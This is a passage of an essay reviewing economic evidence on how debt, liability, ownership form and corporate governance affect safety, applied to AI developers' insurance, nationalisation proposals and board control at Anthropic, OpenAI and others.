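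The estimates in the last column are less certain than the others. One standard deviation of cash flow was 14.6% of a company's assets, more than three times the change that Cohn and Wardlaw think the tax holiday or the credit squeeze caused.

The credit squeeze is the weakest of the three tests, because companies with a lot of debt due were in different industries from the others and their injury rates were already moving differently. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. The tax holiday test is the most convincing, because injury rates at the two groups of workplaces had moved almost identically before the holiday. Cohn and Wardlaw argue that a hidden factor is unlikely to have produced the same result in three unrelated events. An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found fewer safety violations at companies with more debt, but its sample was small, and a company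 can cut safety spending without breaking a rule.

Debt also seems to increase product failures. In *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures*, Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam (2017) studied this link using two events that reduced cash flow across industries. Companies with more debt, or closer to default, were more likely to recall a product, and their recalls were more frequent and more severe. Companies with more debt due when the financial crisis began also had more recalls.

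Lenders can add to the pressure, because a company that breaks the conditions of its loan gives them power to demand cost cuts. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplace safety worsened after such breaches.

### Profits and air accidents

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 American airlines between 1957 and 1986. When an airline's operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was 7.6 percentage points higher, its accident rate the next year was 7.4% lower. At the average accident rate of the early 1980s, that means 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42. The link was stronger when Rose compared each airline with itself over time, so it doesn't just reflect some airlines having better managers.

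The link was strongest for small airlines, with no clear link for the largest. Rose suggested that large airlines may find it easier to raise money, or that the Federal Aviation Administration may leave them less freedom to cut corners. She couldn't tell whether the small airlines were short of cash or had owners with little left to lose.

Later research complicates her result. In a study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007, reported by Brigham Young University, airlines were safest when their profits were far above or far below target. Each 10% deviation from the target was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. If this is right, managers close to a target may be the most tempted to spend less on safety, though Madsen, who led the research, doubted that they did so consciously.

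### When business is too good

Companies can neglect safety when prices are high as well as when cash is short. In *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022) studied how American metal mines responded to short-term changes in world metal prices, which the mines were too small to cause. When prices rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially. A mine that stops for repairs loses more money when its metal is worth more.

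By contrast, events that gave mines more cash without raising the value of their output reduced injuries. Charles and colleagues conclude that both the cost of stopping production and the extra cash affect injuries, but that the cost of stopping usually matters more. This is better evidence than a simple link between profits and accidents, because it separates the effects of cash and output value, which usually rise together. However, booms aren't always the most dangerous time, since listed coal companies broke more rules when prices fell.

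### When owners don't pay for the damage

The best evidence on limited liability comes from a court ruling about toxic waste. American law lets the government make polluters pay to clean up contaminated sites, at an average cost of $43 million. If a subsidiary goes bankrupt, the government may try to collect from its parent company. Courts in some regions used to hold a parent liable if it controlled the subsidiary or could have done so, while courts elsewhere used a narrower test. In 1998, the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Bestfoods* that a parent was liable as an operator only if it had run the polluting site directly. The ruling therefore narrowed parents' liability in the first group of regions and left it much the same in the others.

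Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, compared plants in the two sets of regions and found that the better-protected plants released 5% to 9% more toxic waste into the ground over the next five years. Their comparison is unusually careful because it sets plants against others that had the same parent or used the same chemicals. The better-protected plants didn't produce more or hire more people, but they made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to their equipment and processes.

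Pollution rose most at subsidiaries with weak finances, where the ruling was most likely to protect the parent from having to pay for damage. It also rose more where the parent was close to financial distress or already owed money for environmental damage. Akey and Appel suggest that these parents may have saved on prevention to pay more urgent bills. If so, a shortage of cash gave them a reason to cut prevention, and limited liability reduced what they might have to pay for the resulting damage. The increase was also larger where the parent was listed and where executives' pay rose with share price volatility.

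Evidence is mixed on whether companies in general take bigger risks when they are near bankruptcy. Akey and Appel cite several studies that found they do and three that didn't, including one by Gilje.

Having money to lose makes a company careful only if it expects to have to pay for the damage it causes. DuPont, a large and respected chemical company, released the toxic chemical PFOA for six decades. Shapira and Zingales (2026) use the case in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* to explain how lawsuits, regulation and concern for reputation can all fail at the same time.

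### Who would pay for a large AI harm?

Insurance would cover only a small part of a large claim against an AI developer. In October 2025, OpenAI had about $300 million of cover for new AI risks and was considering setting aside investors' money for lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Anthropic was using its own money to help pay a $1.5 billion settlement, about five times OpenAI's cover.

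A year later, the insurance on offer still fell short of the biggest AI developers' potential liabilities. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers who specialise in AI put those liabilities in the tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars. Munich Re, one of the world's largest insurers, offered cover for AI errors of up to $50 million. George Lewin-Smith, who runs the AI insurer Testudo, said that the largest developers would buy billions of dollars of cover if anyone sold it. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* quotes Anthropic's warning to prospective shareholders that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

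Insurers can afford to cover house fires because most houses don't burn at the same time. A fault in a widely used AI model could harm thousands of businesses at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but couldn't price a failure that spread to thousands, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. For example, if 3,000 businesses each claimed $5 million, claims would total $15 billion.

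Insurers are also limiting what ordinary business policies cover. Until recently, many policies covered AI by default because they didn't mention it. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard wording most American insurers use, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm from generative AI. The broadest one removes cover for injury, property damage and defamation, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Digi24's *Avertismentul Anthropic* reports that cyber insurance wouldn't fill the whole gap, because it usually excludes physical harm.

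By mid-2026, insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions with regulators across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic's IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*, but had made limited use of them. AIG, for example, asked for permission to exclude AI but said it had no immediate plans to do so. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" On Coverage* (2026) argues that many traditional policies still cover AI losses. The exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI. Those businesses may ask developers to promise to pay for any damage, which would give developers another reason to take care.

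Insurers could also make developers more careful by inspecting them. The insurer Armilla tests models for weaknesses before it covers them, according to Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026). But an insurer that can lose at most $50 million has little reason to distinguish a $1 billion disaster from a $100 billion one, and more reason to look for frequent, moderate errors. Some insurance officials want the government to cover the largest losses. This would help victims, but unless the government charged developers for the risk, it would also reduce what their owners stood to lose.

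### Do AI developers need more money or more to lose?

The largest AI developers aren't short of cash in the way that small airlines were. Anthropic, for example, can pay for safety tests with the money from its listing. The metal mines are a closer comparison, because a developer's main cost of testing is probably lost sales. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to IT Masters Mag's *IPO de Anthropic*. If a new model would raise that revenue by a tenth, delaying it by a month would cost about $270 million in sales. More cash wouldn't reduce that loss, but it would make it easier to bear.

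Like Microsoft, Anthropic is valuable enough that its shareholders would bear nearly all of a $10 billion judgment. But its value depends on the profits investors expect, and most of it isn't cash. A disaster large enough to produce a huge claim could also drive away customers and investors just when the company needed to raise money to pay its victims. So for the worst accidents, the developers' owners have less to lose than the public.

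Like DuPont, a developer may also expect never to have to pay for the harm it causes. A victim of a cyberattack, for example, might not be able to prove which model the attackers used. However, a 1996 law that largely protects social media companies from claims over what their users post may not protect AI developers as effectively, according to Moody's Analytics, because their models help to create the content.

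A developer inside a larger group may have further protection. If Google DeepMind or xAI caused a disaster, victims might have to show that Alphabet or SpaceX was responsible before they could collect from the parent. The *Bestfoods* ruling covers only certain clean-up costs, and courts could treat AI differently. If courts did protect parent companies, Akey and Appel's results suggest that AI laboratories inside large companies would spend less on prevention.

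Cash shortages could still affect smaller developers, or a large one whose sales didn't cover its bills for computing power. Such a developer would have less money for testing and owners with less to lose, like the distressed parent companies in the toxic waste study. Rescuing it might help, depending on how the money could be used. Money restricted to testing would resemble the extra cash that made the metal mines safer. If the developer spent the money on chips for a more profitable model, each week of testing would cost it more in lost sales, much as higher metal prices made stopping work more expensive for the mines.

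## Do mutuals, foundations and governments take less risk as owners?

Shareholders can profit from gambles because other people bear part of the losses. Other owners have less to gain this way, including the customers who own mutuals, the nonprofit foundations that control some large businesses, and the governments that run many power plants, hospitals and water supplies. AI developers have borrowed from these forms of ownership. A foundation controls OpenAI, and a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors. In studies of older organisations, mutuals gambled less than companies with shareholders, and foundations were patient owners. But government-owned facilities broke more environmental rules than private ones.

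### Why depositors dislike gambles

American savings and loan associations and savings banks, together called thrifts, take deposits and lend mainly to home buyers. Some are owned by shareholders and others, called mutuals, by their depositors. Both follow the same regulations, so comparing them is a good way to study the effects of ownership.

Suppose a thrift has assets of 100 and owes its depositors 95, leaving 5 for its owners. It can make a property loan that is equally likely to gain 10 or lose 12. The loan loses 1 on average, but shareholders would either gain 10 or lose their 5, an average gain of 2.5. Depositors would bear the other 7 of the loss. If the depositors own the thrift, they gain 10 or lose the full 12, so they turn the loan down.

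With deposit insurance, the 7 would fall on the insurer, but depositor-owners would still have less reason to gamble than shareholders because little of the gain would reach them. Sharma's *Government Assistance and Moral Hazard* describes them as receiving fixed interest. *Organizational Form and Thrift Risk During the US Housing Boom and Bust* (Balla, Prescott and Rosenberger, 2025) adds that depositors can't sell their stake and usually either don't vote or let the managers vote for them.

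A mutual thrift's managers therefore decide how much risk to take. They typically earn a fixed salary without shares or options, and they could lose it if the thrift fails. They may overpay themselves or run the thrift badly, but they have little reason to take large risks.

### What happened when mutuals sold shares

High interest rates ruined many thrifts in the early 1980s, and the government responded by letting thrifts make riskier loans with less capital. Many mutuals then converted to stock ownership by selling shares. The economist Benjamin Esty studied the industry between 1982 and 1988. According to Sharma, he found that thrifts with shareholders made riskier investments than mutuals, and that mutuals took more risk after they converted.

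Esty (1997), in *A case study of organizational form and risk shifting*, also followed two thrifts that were similar before 1983. One converted, and only then adopted a riskier strategy. It eventually failed, after making significant payouts to its controlling shareholders. This is a clear example of risk-shifting, though a single pair can't show how common it was.

In 1992, Simons, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, studied thrifts across New England. Of the 468 operating there at the start of 1983, 128 later converted to shareholder ownership, 68 of them in 1986. The table compares her figures with Balla and colleagues' national figures. In its first three rows, the thrifts with shareholders are savings banks that converted in 1986 or 1987.

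| | Mutuals | Thrifts with shareholders |
|---|---|---|
| New England: capital as a share of assets, 1988 | 8.7% | 10.6% |
| New England: highest share of assets funded by short-term or brokered money | Under 1% | 6.2% |
| New England: loan losses in 1990 | 0.8% of loans | 2.1% of loans |
| New England: failed between 1983 and early 1992 | 4% | 11% |
| United States: failed between 2007 and 2013 | 2.3% | 11.5% |

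The converted thrifts had more capital than the mutuals, which should have helped them survive the property slump, but they had used the new money to grow by as much as 30% a year and to lend more to builders and commercial landlords. This fits the evidence that extra money doesn't necessarily make a company more careful if it can use that money for growth.

Managers had a personal financial reason to convert. Managers and directors bought 20% of the shares in a typical conversion, while fewer than 5% of depositors used their right to buy any. Shares in 55 thrifts that converted in 1986 had risen by an average of 62% by March 1987. But Simons found no sign that the managers foresaw the crash and sold. During 1987 they were more likely to add to their holdings than to reduce them, so many probably believed in the loans they were making.

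The thrifts that converted already made more risky loans than other mutuals between 1983 and 1985, and the gap grew after they converted. Conversion seems to have encouraged managers who already liked risk, so the difference in failure rates overstates the effect of ownership.

Balla and colleagues adjusted for some of these differences in a study of 1,160 smaller thrifts during the housing bust. After they accounted for each thrift's finances in 2006 and the local economy, the predicted failure rate of an average thrift was about 2.5%, rising to about 4.4% if it had shareholders, a much smaller gap than the one in the table. But the adjustment may remove too much of the gap, because the finances of 2006 partly reflect risks the owners had chosen. Loans to builders and land developers were the only kind of lending that predicted failure, and during the boom mutuals increased their share of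 these loans by 1.8 percentage points less than thrifts with shareholders did.

In *Hedging and Coordinated Risk Management* (1998), Schrand and Unal studied 81 thrifts that converted from mutual to stock ownership between 1984 and 1988. After converting, the thrifts protected themselves better against changes in interest rates, which they could do cheaply, but took more risk in lending, where they expected to profit from their knowledge of borrowers. An AI developer that sells shares might likewise get better at preventing outages while taking more risk with what it releases.

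### Careful but less responsive

Mutuals took less risk on average, but they responded less when the government changed its policy on rescues. Until 1989, the government often gave failing thrifts money to stay open. It then replaced the agency that did this with one that could only sell failed thrifts or shut them down. Sharma found that thrifts with shareholders moved into safer assets, while mutuals hardly changed. She estimates that if rescues had still been available, the thrifts with shareholders would have lent $2.14 billion more and held $4.5 billion less in securities, which are safer than the loans.

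Her explanation is that mutuals hadn't been taking extra risk in the hope of a rescue, so they had little to cut back. A weak response to a signal can therefore mean that an owner was already careful. The rule change also shows that shareholders will cut risk quickly once they expect to bear the losses.

### The cost of doing without shareholders

A traditional mutual can't sell shares, so its capital comes almost entirely from past profits. That would make the form useless to an AI developer that needs tens of billions of dollars before it has any profits. A 1987 law lets thrifts sell a minority stake to outside investors while depositors keep control.

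Balla and colleagues counted 67 of these hybrids in 2006, and only one failed over the next seven years. The typical hybrid had grown faster and lent more to builders than the typical mutual. Sixty-seven thrifts are too few to show that hybrids are as safe as other mutuals, but their record suggests that outside money does less harm when investors don't control the company. OpenAI and Anthropic have also tried to raise outside money without giving investors control. Balla and colleagues warn that hybrids can come to behave like ordinary stock companies if they pay managers in shares, as AI developers do.

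A mutual protects depositors partly because the depositors own it. If customers owned an AI developer, they would have a strong reason to make it protect their data, but not much more reason than shareholders do to prevent harm to outsiders.

### Danish companies controlled by foundations

An industrial foundation is a nonprofit body that owns a controlling stake in a business. It has no owners, and its board usually chooses its own successors. Foundations control the drug maker Novo Nordisk and the brewer Carlsberg, and *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* also lists Bosch, Rolex and the Indian group Tata. Industrial foundations are most common in Denmark, where they account for about 10% of private business, according to Copenhagen Business School's *Industrial foundations live forever*.

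Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, found that among the 300 largest Danish companies between 1982 and 1992, those controlled by foundations performed slightly better than those with personal owners or scattered shareholders. Economic theory suggests that foundation-owned companies should perform badly, because nobody on the foundation's board gets rich if the company does well, nobody can take the company over if it does badly, and the foundation has most of its wealth in one business.

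Later work by Thomsen and co-authors compared nearly all of Denmark's foundation-owned companies with other companies. The foundation-owned companies replaced their managers less often, had less debt and scored higher on an index of long-term behaviour in finance, investment and employment. They also survived longer, and the business school puts the lifespan of industrial foundations at five times that of other types of company.

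The survival of foundation-owned companies is weaker evidence of good management than it appears. Founders probably give businesses to foundations after those businesses have succeeded, so these companies may have been stronger to begin with. Many ordinary companies also disappear because a rival buys them, whereas a foundation can refuse to sell. Low management turnover could reflect patience or a failure to remove bad managers, although the profit figures make the second less likely.

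Most of these results concern patience, and none measures accidents, injuries or pollution. Low debt comes closest to a safety result, because Cohn and Wardlaw found higher injury rates at companies with more debt. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of evidence from several countries, calls foundation ownership "socially responsive". But an owner can spend profits on good causes without making the company less harmful. The Carlsberg foundation, for example, funds scientific research with profits from beer.

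Patience would still help with some safety problems. A foundation that never intends to sell can ignore the share price, so it would avoid the short-termism in Stein's model and run any test that saves the company more than it costs. But it would have no such financial reason to prevent harm that nobody traces back to the company. A controlling foundation could also block the kind of takeover Hart and Zingales feared, because it can refuse to sell.

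The arrangement depends on the foundation's board continuing to care about its purpose. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* notes that courts or regulators supervise foundations in many countries, though some do so more strictly than others, and that board members who don't share in the profits may lack motivation to run the company well. The 2023 review warns that foundation ownership works only where governance is good, which "cannot be taken for granted".

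### Government-owned power plants, hospitals and water utilities

Governments don't need to satisfy shareholders, so they might put safety ahead of profit. Konisky and Teodoro (2016), in *When Governments Regulate Governments*, tested this by comparing public and private facilities that did the same work under the same American environmental laws. They studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals covered by the Clean Air Act, and 4,277 water utilities covered by the Safe Drinking Water Act. Governments owned 11% of the power plants, 18% of the hospitals and 89% of the water utilities.

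The table gives their results as reported in *Public agencies less likely than private firms to comply with environmental regulations* (2015), a university summary of the research.

| | Violations at public facilities, compared with private ones | Punishment of public violators, compared with private ones |
|---|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals, 2000–2011 | 9% more likely to break air pollution rules; 20% more likely to commit high-priority violations | 1% less likely to receive a sanction; 20% less likely to pay a fine |
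| Water utilities, 2010–2013 | 14% more health violations; 29% more monitoring violations | 3% less likely to face formal enforcement |

These percentages make the differences in drinking water look larger than they are. The average utility had only 0.15 health violations a year, and public ownership added about 0.02, or one extra violation every fifty years. Public ownership also added 0.18 monitoring violations a year, or one every five or six years.

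Monitoring violations reflect an owner's behaviour better than health violations do. A polluted river can cause a health violation whoever owns the utility, but a monitoring violation usually means that staff failed to take a sample, analyse it properly or report the result. Public utilities were therefore weakest at testing, the task most like an AI developer's safety evaluations.

Konisky and Teodoro explain the difference by comparing the downsides of obeying a rule with those of breaking it. A private utility can often pass the cost of new equipment on to its customers. The manager of a public one has to persuade politicians to raise prices or taxes, and voters may object. A public utility also has less to lose by breaking the rules. It rarely faces competitors, a fine takes money from the same public that the regulator is protecting, and the regulator can't realistically close it. They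 note, for example, that the Environmental Protection Agency couldn't realistically shut down the US Navy.

Public bodies may also get the rules changed. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, resisted the Endangered Species Act when it was building the Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress then gave the dam an exemption.

The study compares different facilities rather than following the same ones through a change of owner, so it is weaker evidence than the coal mine studies. Public hospitals and utilities may take on harder work, because governments often have to serve people whom private companies won't. Konisky and Teodoro adjusted for local poverty, unemployment and several other conditions, but they couldn't rule this out. Konisky cautioned that privatisation can cause other problems, and suggested giving public agencies more help and stronger incentives to comply.

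In *Is public ownership or privatisation better*, McGaughey (2025) compares wealthy countries and reaches a more favourable view of public ownership. He argues that governments run an industry better than private owners do when new firms can't realistically enter it, but worse when new firms can. In his data, publicly owned water is cleaner and cheaper, and publicly owned railways charge lower fares. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the countries differ in many other ways. His results don't contradict Konisky and Teodoro's, because a public utility could deliver cheap, clean water in most years and still miss more of its tests than a private one.

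It isn't clear which side of McGaughey's line AI falls on. Few companies can pay to train a leading model, which suggests that newcomers can't enter. But several Chinese developers give away models only months behind the leaders'.

### Would nationalising AI developers make them safer?

In August 2026, Schneier and Sanders argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government should take over the two companies if investors give up on them. They argue that the companies may never earn a lasting profit, because their models are expensive to train, lose their value within months and compete with similar models that rivals give away. Under their proposal, the government would run research as a national laboratory overseen by Congress, and computing power as a regulated utility, like water or electricity. Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already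 have public AI laboratories.

Investors hadn't rejected either company by December 2026, so the proposal is a plan for a crash, though it clearly also reflects a belief that public ownership would be better in principle.

Konisky and Teodoro's results are a problem for Schneier and Sanders's proposal, which would imitate the water and power industries. If a government laboratory skipped a safety test, a regulator could fine it only by moving public money around, and couldn't easily shut it down. If the regulator tried, the laboratory could ask Congress for an exemption, as the Tennessee Valley Authority did. The laboratory would also have to compete with schools and hospitals for money for testing.

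Konisky and Teodoro measured whether facilities obeyed existing rules, but private AI developers face few compulsory safety rules, so nationalising them would give up little enforcement. It could also remove a source of danger that such rules don't address. Schneier and Sanders want public laboratories to cooperate, stop repeating each other's huge training runs and give up the goal of replacing people with artificial general intelligence. A company that needs investors can't easily do any of this, but Congress could require it of public laboratories and refuse to fund anything else.

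The timing they propose also helps their case, because a developer that investors had abandoned would resemble the distressed companies that cut back on prevention in other industries. A government laboratory might well be safer than such a developer, even with unreliable testing.

Public ownership of two companies wouldn't end the race, because Google, Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers would still be competing. Schneier and Sanders would cut researchers' pay to civil service levels and let those who object leave, so some of the best would probably join those rivals. Governments also have military reasons to want the most capable models, and could race harder than a company would. Several readers of Schneier's blog said they didn't trust the current administration to use the companies for the public good. An election could bring in a better administration, but it could also replace a careful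 one with a reckless one.

### Which features of ownership mattered?

Managers of mutual thrifts had little reason to gamble because they could lose their jobs if the thrift failed but gained little if a risky loan paid off. Government managers don't profit from gambles either, but their facilities rarely close, so they lose little when something goes wrong and had less reason to take precautions such as testing the water. An owner with no interest in profit may therefore prevent recklessness but not neglect.

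Risk-taking also depends on whether people can sell their stakes. When a mutual converted, its customers and regulators stayed much the same, but its managers could now own shares that rose in value as it grew. A foundation that doesn't sell its shares avoids this incentive itself but doesn't remove it for the people who run the company. At OpenAI and Anthropic, many of the employees who build and test the models own shares, so they can still gain from a fast release whatever the foundation or the trust wants.

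Finally, these forms of ownership differ in how much they rely on someone to enforce their purpose. Mutual thrifts avoided gambles without being ordered to, because caution suited their managers. Public utilities needed a regulator willing to punish them, and regulators were often reluctant. Foundations depend on a few board members who may have nobody above them. AI developers have mostly copied the foundation form, for which there is good evidence of patience but very little evidence of safety.

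## Who can overrule whom at an AI developer?

OpenAI and Anthropic each adapted the foundation ownership model, and the details determine who would win a dispute inside the company. For example, two days before a release, testers might find that a model can guide an amateur through a break-in at a hospital's computer network. A fix would take three months, and the delay would cost $3 billion in sales. Someone at every developer can hold the model back, but developers differ in who can overrule that person.

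| Developer | Who can hold the model back | Who inside the company can reverse that |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive, or a majority of the seven directors | The board can overrule the chief executive |
| OpenAI | The chief executive, the company's board, or the foundation's safety committee | The foundation's board, which appoints the company's directors and the committee |
| Google DeepMind | Its own chief executive, or Alphabet's | Alphabet's board, which its two founders can replace if they vote together |
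| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Nobody |
| Microsoft | The chief executive or the board | Shareholders, by electing a new board |

These are formal powers. OpenAI's directors used theirs in November 2023 to dismiss the chief executive, and he was back within days.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The structure that Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes has five classes of shares. Two of them consist of a single share.

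| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, staff and founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google, and a charitable fund | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | A few special matters | No |
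| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |

The Class F share keeps 50.1% of the vote no matter how many new shares Anthropic sells. Each founder's ordinary shares add about 1.6%, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Shares of founders and insiders before and after the offering*, so the founders cast about 61% of the vote when they all agree. A simple majority of the founders directs the Class F share, so four people with less than 6% of the profits between them can win any general vote. If the founders can't reach a majority, the Class F votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so the other shareholders decide. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) reports that the first draft of the prospectus had no Class F share and a later draft added it.

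Managers decide whether to release a model, and the board can overrule them. Shareholders don't vote on releases. Their votes matter mainly for electing the three directors the trust doesn't choose and for blocking a takeover.

Suppose Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to release the model despite the failed test, and the trust wants him to wait. The trustees can't order him to wait or dismiss him. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026). They can act only through the directors they elect, who hold four of the seven board seats, a majority. But according to Infobae's *Los siete fundadores de Anthropic tendrán la mitad de los votos* (2026), the trust can't fill or empty one of those four seats without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders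 will probably control, and employees vote if the company and the trust disagree.

The trust and the founders can therefore each count on three directors. If none of the six switches sides, the seventh director decides. If that director votes to release the model, the trust has no good way to respond, because the only directors it can remove on its own already agree with it. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, similarly told the Associated Press that a trust in dispute with the directors would have to remove them, and might not be able to remove a majority.

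A vacant board seat can also affect who has the final say. In October, loops (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, that one of the four board seats the trust fills had been vacant since a director resigned in May. The charter at the time let the chief executive break ties, so until the trust filled the seat, Amodei would have decided any vote that split three to three.

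The trust would also have to hear about the failed test. Anthropic's charter gave it advance notice of certain major board actions, as the trust's own lawyers explained in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). Before the listing, these included handing over a sufficiently capable model to someone else and transferring a majority of the shares. An ordinary release to customers may not count. Even with notice, the trustees might find the test hard to judge. In October 2026 the four sitting trustees were the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. In 2023 they had included Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The blog thezvi concluded from a close reading of the prospectus that the trust looked well suited to governing a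 company but did not look like an AI safety body. Trustees with this background could still judge whether managers were hiding something, but they would need someone else to explain what the test meant.

### Ending the trust

The founders can also abolish the trust if all seven agree and a majority of shareholders' votes support it, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). Roberto Tallarita, who teaches corporate law at Harvard, told NPR that founders and employees could ally against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a model. thezvi also read the prospectus as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust, so the founders probably can't do it alone.

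This gives the staff real power over the trust. According to thezvi, employees get their Class E votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. If those votes count in such a dispute, the employees who pledged the most would have the most say. Their pledges could make them more willing to accept a delay, although most of them own other shares too.

Organising a vote takes weeks, so it could hardly save a release planned for a few days' time. The possibility of a vote could matter more before any dispute starts, because trustees who know that the founders and staff can abolish the trust may choose directors whom both will accept.

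The rule used to favour investors. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (ailabwatch) reports that the ways to change the provisions on the trust under an earlier charter included approval by holders of 85% of all votes. In May 2026, *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) still described a "kill switch" that let a large majority of shareholders remove the trust, though Anthropic hadn't published its full terms. Under the arrangement NPR describes, a single founder can save the trust. The trust is therefore safer from investors than it was, but no safer from the founders if they all agree.

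### When the founders leave

A founder loses their place in the company that holds the Class F share by resigning, dying, selling too many shares or giving the others "cause" to remove them, according to Reuters' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. The share keeps its 50.1% of the vote as founders leave, so if only three remained, two of them could win any general vote.

Once fewer than three founders have remained for 90 days, the Class F share and the employees' Class E shares cease to exist. Ordinary shareholders then elect the three directors the founders used to choose. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the board would also become staggered, so only some directors would face election each year and a hostile investor would need longer to replace the board.

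The trust's share does not expire, so its influence should grow as the founders leave. This is the reverse of what usually happens when a founder-controlled company ages. But new managers and shareholders might feel less loyalty to the trust than the people who created it, and nobody has seen how trustees behave after the founders have left.

### What a public benefit corporation must do

Anthropic and the company beneath OpenAI's foundation are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* uses an example from Gadinis to show what this changes. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk was the wrong person to run a public forum, turning down his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above what their advisers thought the company was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could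 also have weighed the effect on the public.

Directors of a public benefit corporation must by law balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Anthropic's stated public benefit is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't fix how much weight each interest gets. A director meets this duty if the decision was informed, the director had no conflict of interest, and at least one person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

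In the example, Anthropic's directors could give up $3 billion to protect hospitals, and a shareholder who sued them would probably lose. They could also decide that the model's benefits outweighed the danger and release it with some warnings, and they would probably win that case too. The duty protects careless directors nearly as well as careful ones, as long as the careless ones document their decisions.

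Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, at a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. The hospital could claim damages after a break-in, but it couldn't ask a court to make the directors weigh its interests beforehand.

A listing makes it easier for shareholders to bring a case. At the offer price of $83, about 24,000 Anthropic shares would be enough, and a pension fund or a group of worried individuals could buy them in an afternoon. At OpenAI, which isn't listed and was valued at $1.25 trillion in November 2026, shareholders would need a 2% stake, worth $25 billion. Few besides the foundation, Microsoft and some other large investors could meet that test, and most of them have other ways to make their views known.

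Delaware also lets a company stop being a public benefit corporation. Unless the charter requires more, the board must propose the change and a majority of the votes must approve it. Anthropic's founders have enough votes to do this, so the protection again depends on who sits on the board.

### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015 and added a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to raise money from investors. In December 2024 it proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business. But the nonprofit is a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California, and each state's attorney general supervises charities on the public's behalf. After talks with both offices, OpenAI announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. Fried and Reiter think investors could have ended the nonprofit's control more easily if OpenAI had started as an ordinary company.

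OpenAI's October 2025 recapitalisation turned the business into a public benefit corporation and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, a 26% stake and the right to appoint and remove every director. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, published the conditions on which she had agreed not to object, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, signed an agreement on similar terms.

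Two of the conditions apply directly to the failed test. Under the first, when the company's directors decide questions of safety and security, they must consider only the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, not shareholders' returns. An OpenAI director is therefore supposed to ignore the $3 billion of lost sales that an Anthropic director may weigh against the danger to hospitals. The second condition keeps the safety and security committee within the foundation. The committee can require extra precautions, and can halt a release even when OpenAI's own rules on test results would have allowed it.

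On paper, OpenAI's committee is a stronger check than Anthropic's trustees because it can act without waiting for the company's board, while the trustees need four directors to agree with them.

A board can normally replace the members of its own committees. In October 2025, seven of the foundation's eight directors also sat on the company's board, including Sam Altman, the chief executive. The exception was Zico Kolter, a computer scientist who chaired the safety committee. The conditions gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who weren't on the company's board. Two out of eight would still be easy to outvote. So if the committee stopped a model, most of the people who could replace its members would also have to explain the lost sales to investors.

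Unlike Anthropic's trust, OpenAI's foundation also has money at stake. It pays for its charitable work out of its shares, so a falling valuation means fewer grants. Its directors don't personally profit from the shares, but those who want to fund medical research have an honourable reason to hope that a model is released on schedule.

The attorneys general are an outside check. They must get advance notice of major governance changes, and they can take a charity to court. They don't depend on OpenAI for money or compete with anyone. But they are unlikely to know about a recent failed test, since the notice they get about governance changes doesn't cover test results.

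### Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Mark Zuckerberg runs Meta and holds about 60% of the shareholder votes. The directors could object if he decided to release a model or to delay it by three months, but he can replace them.

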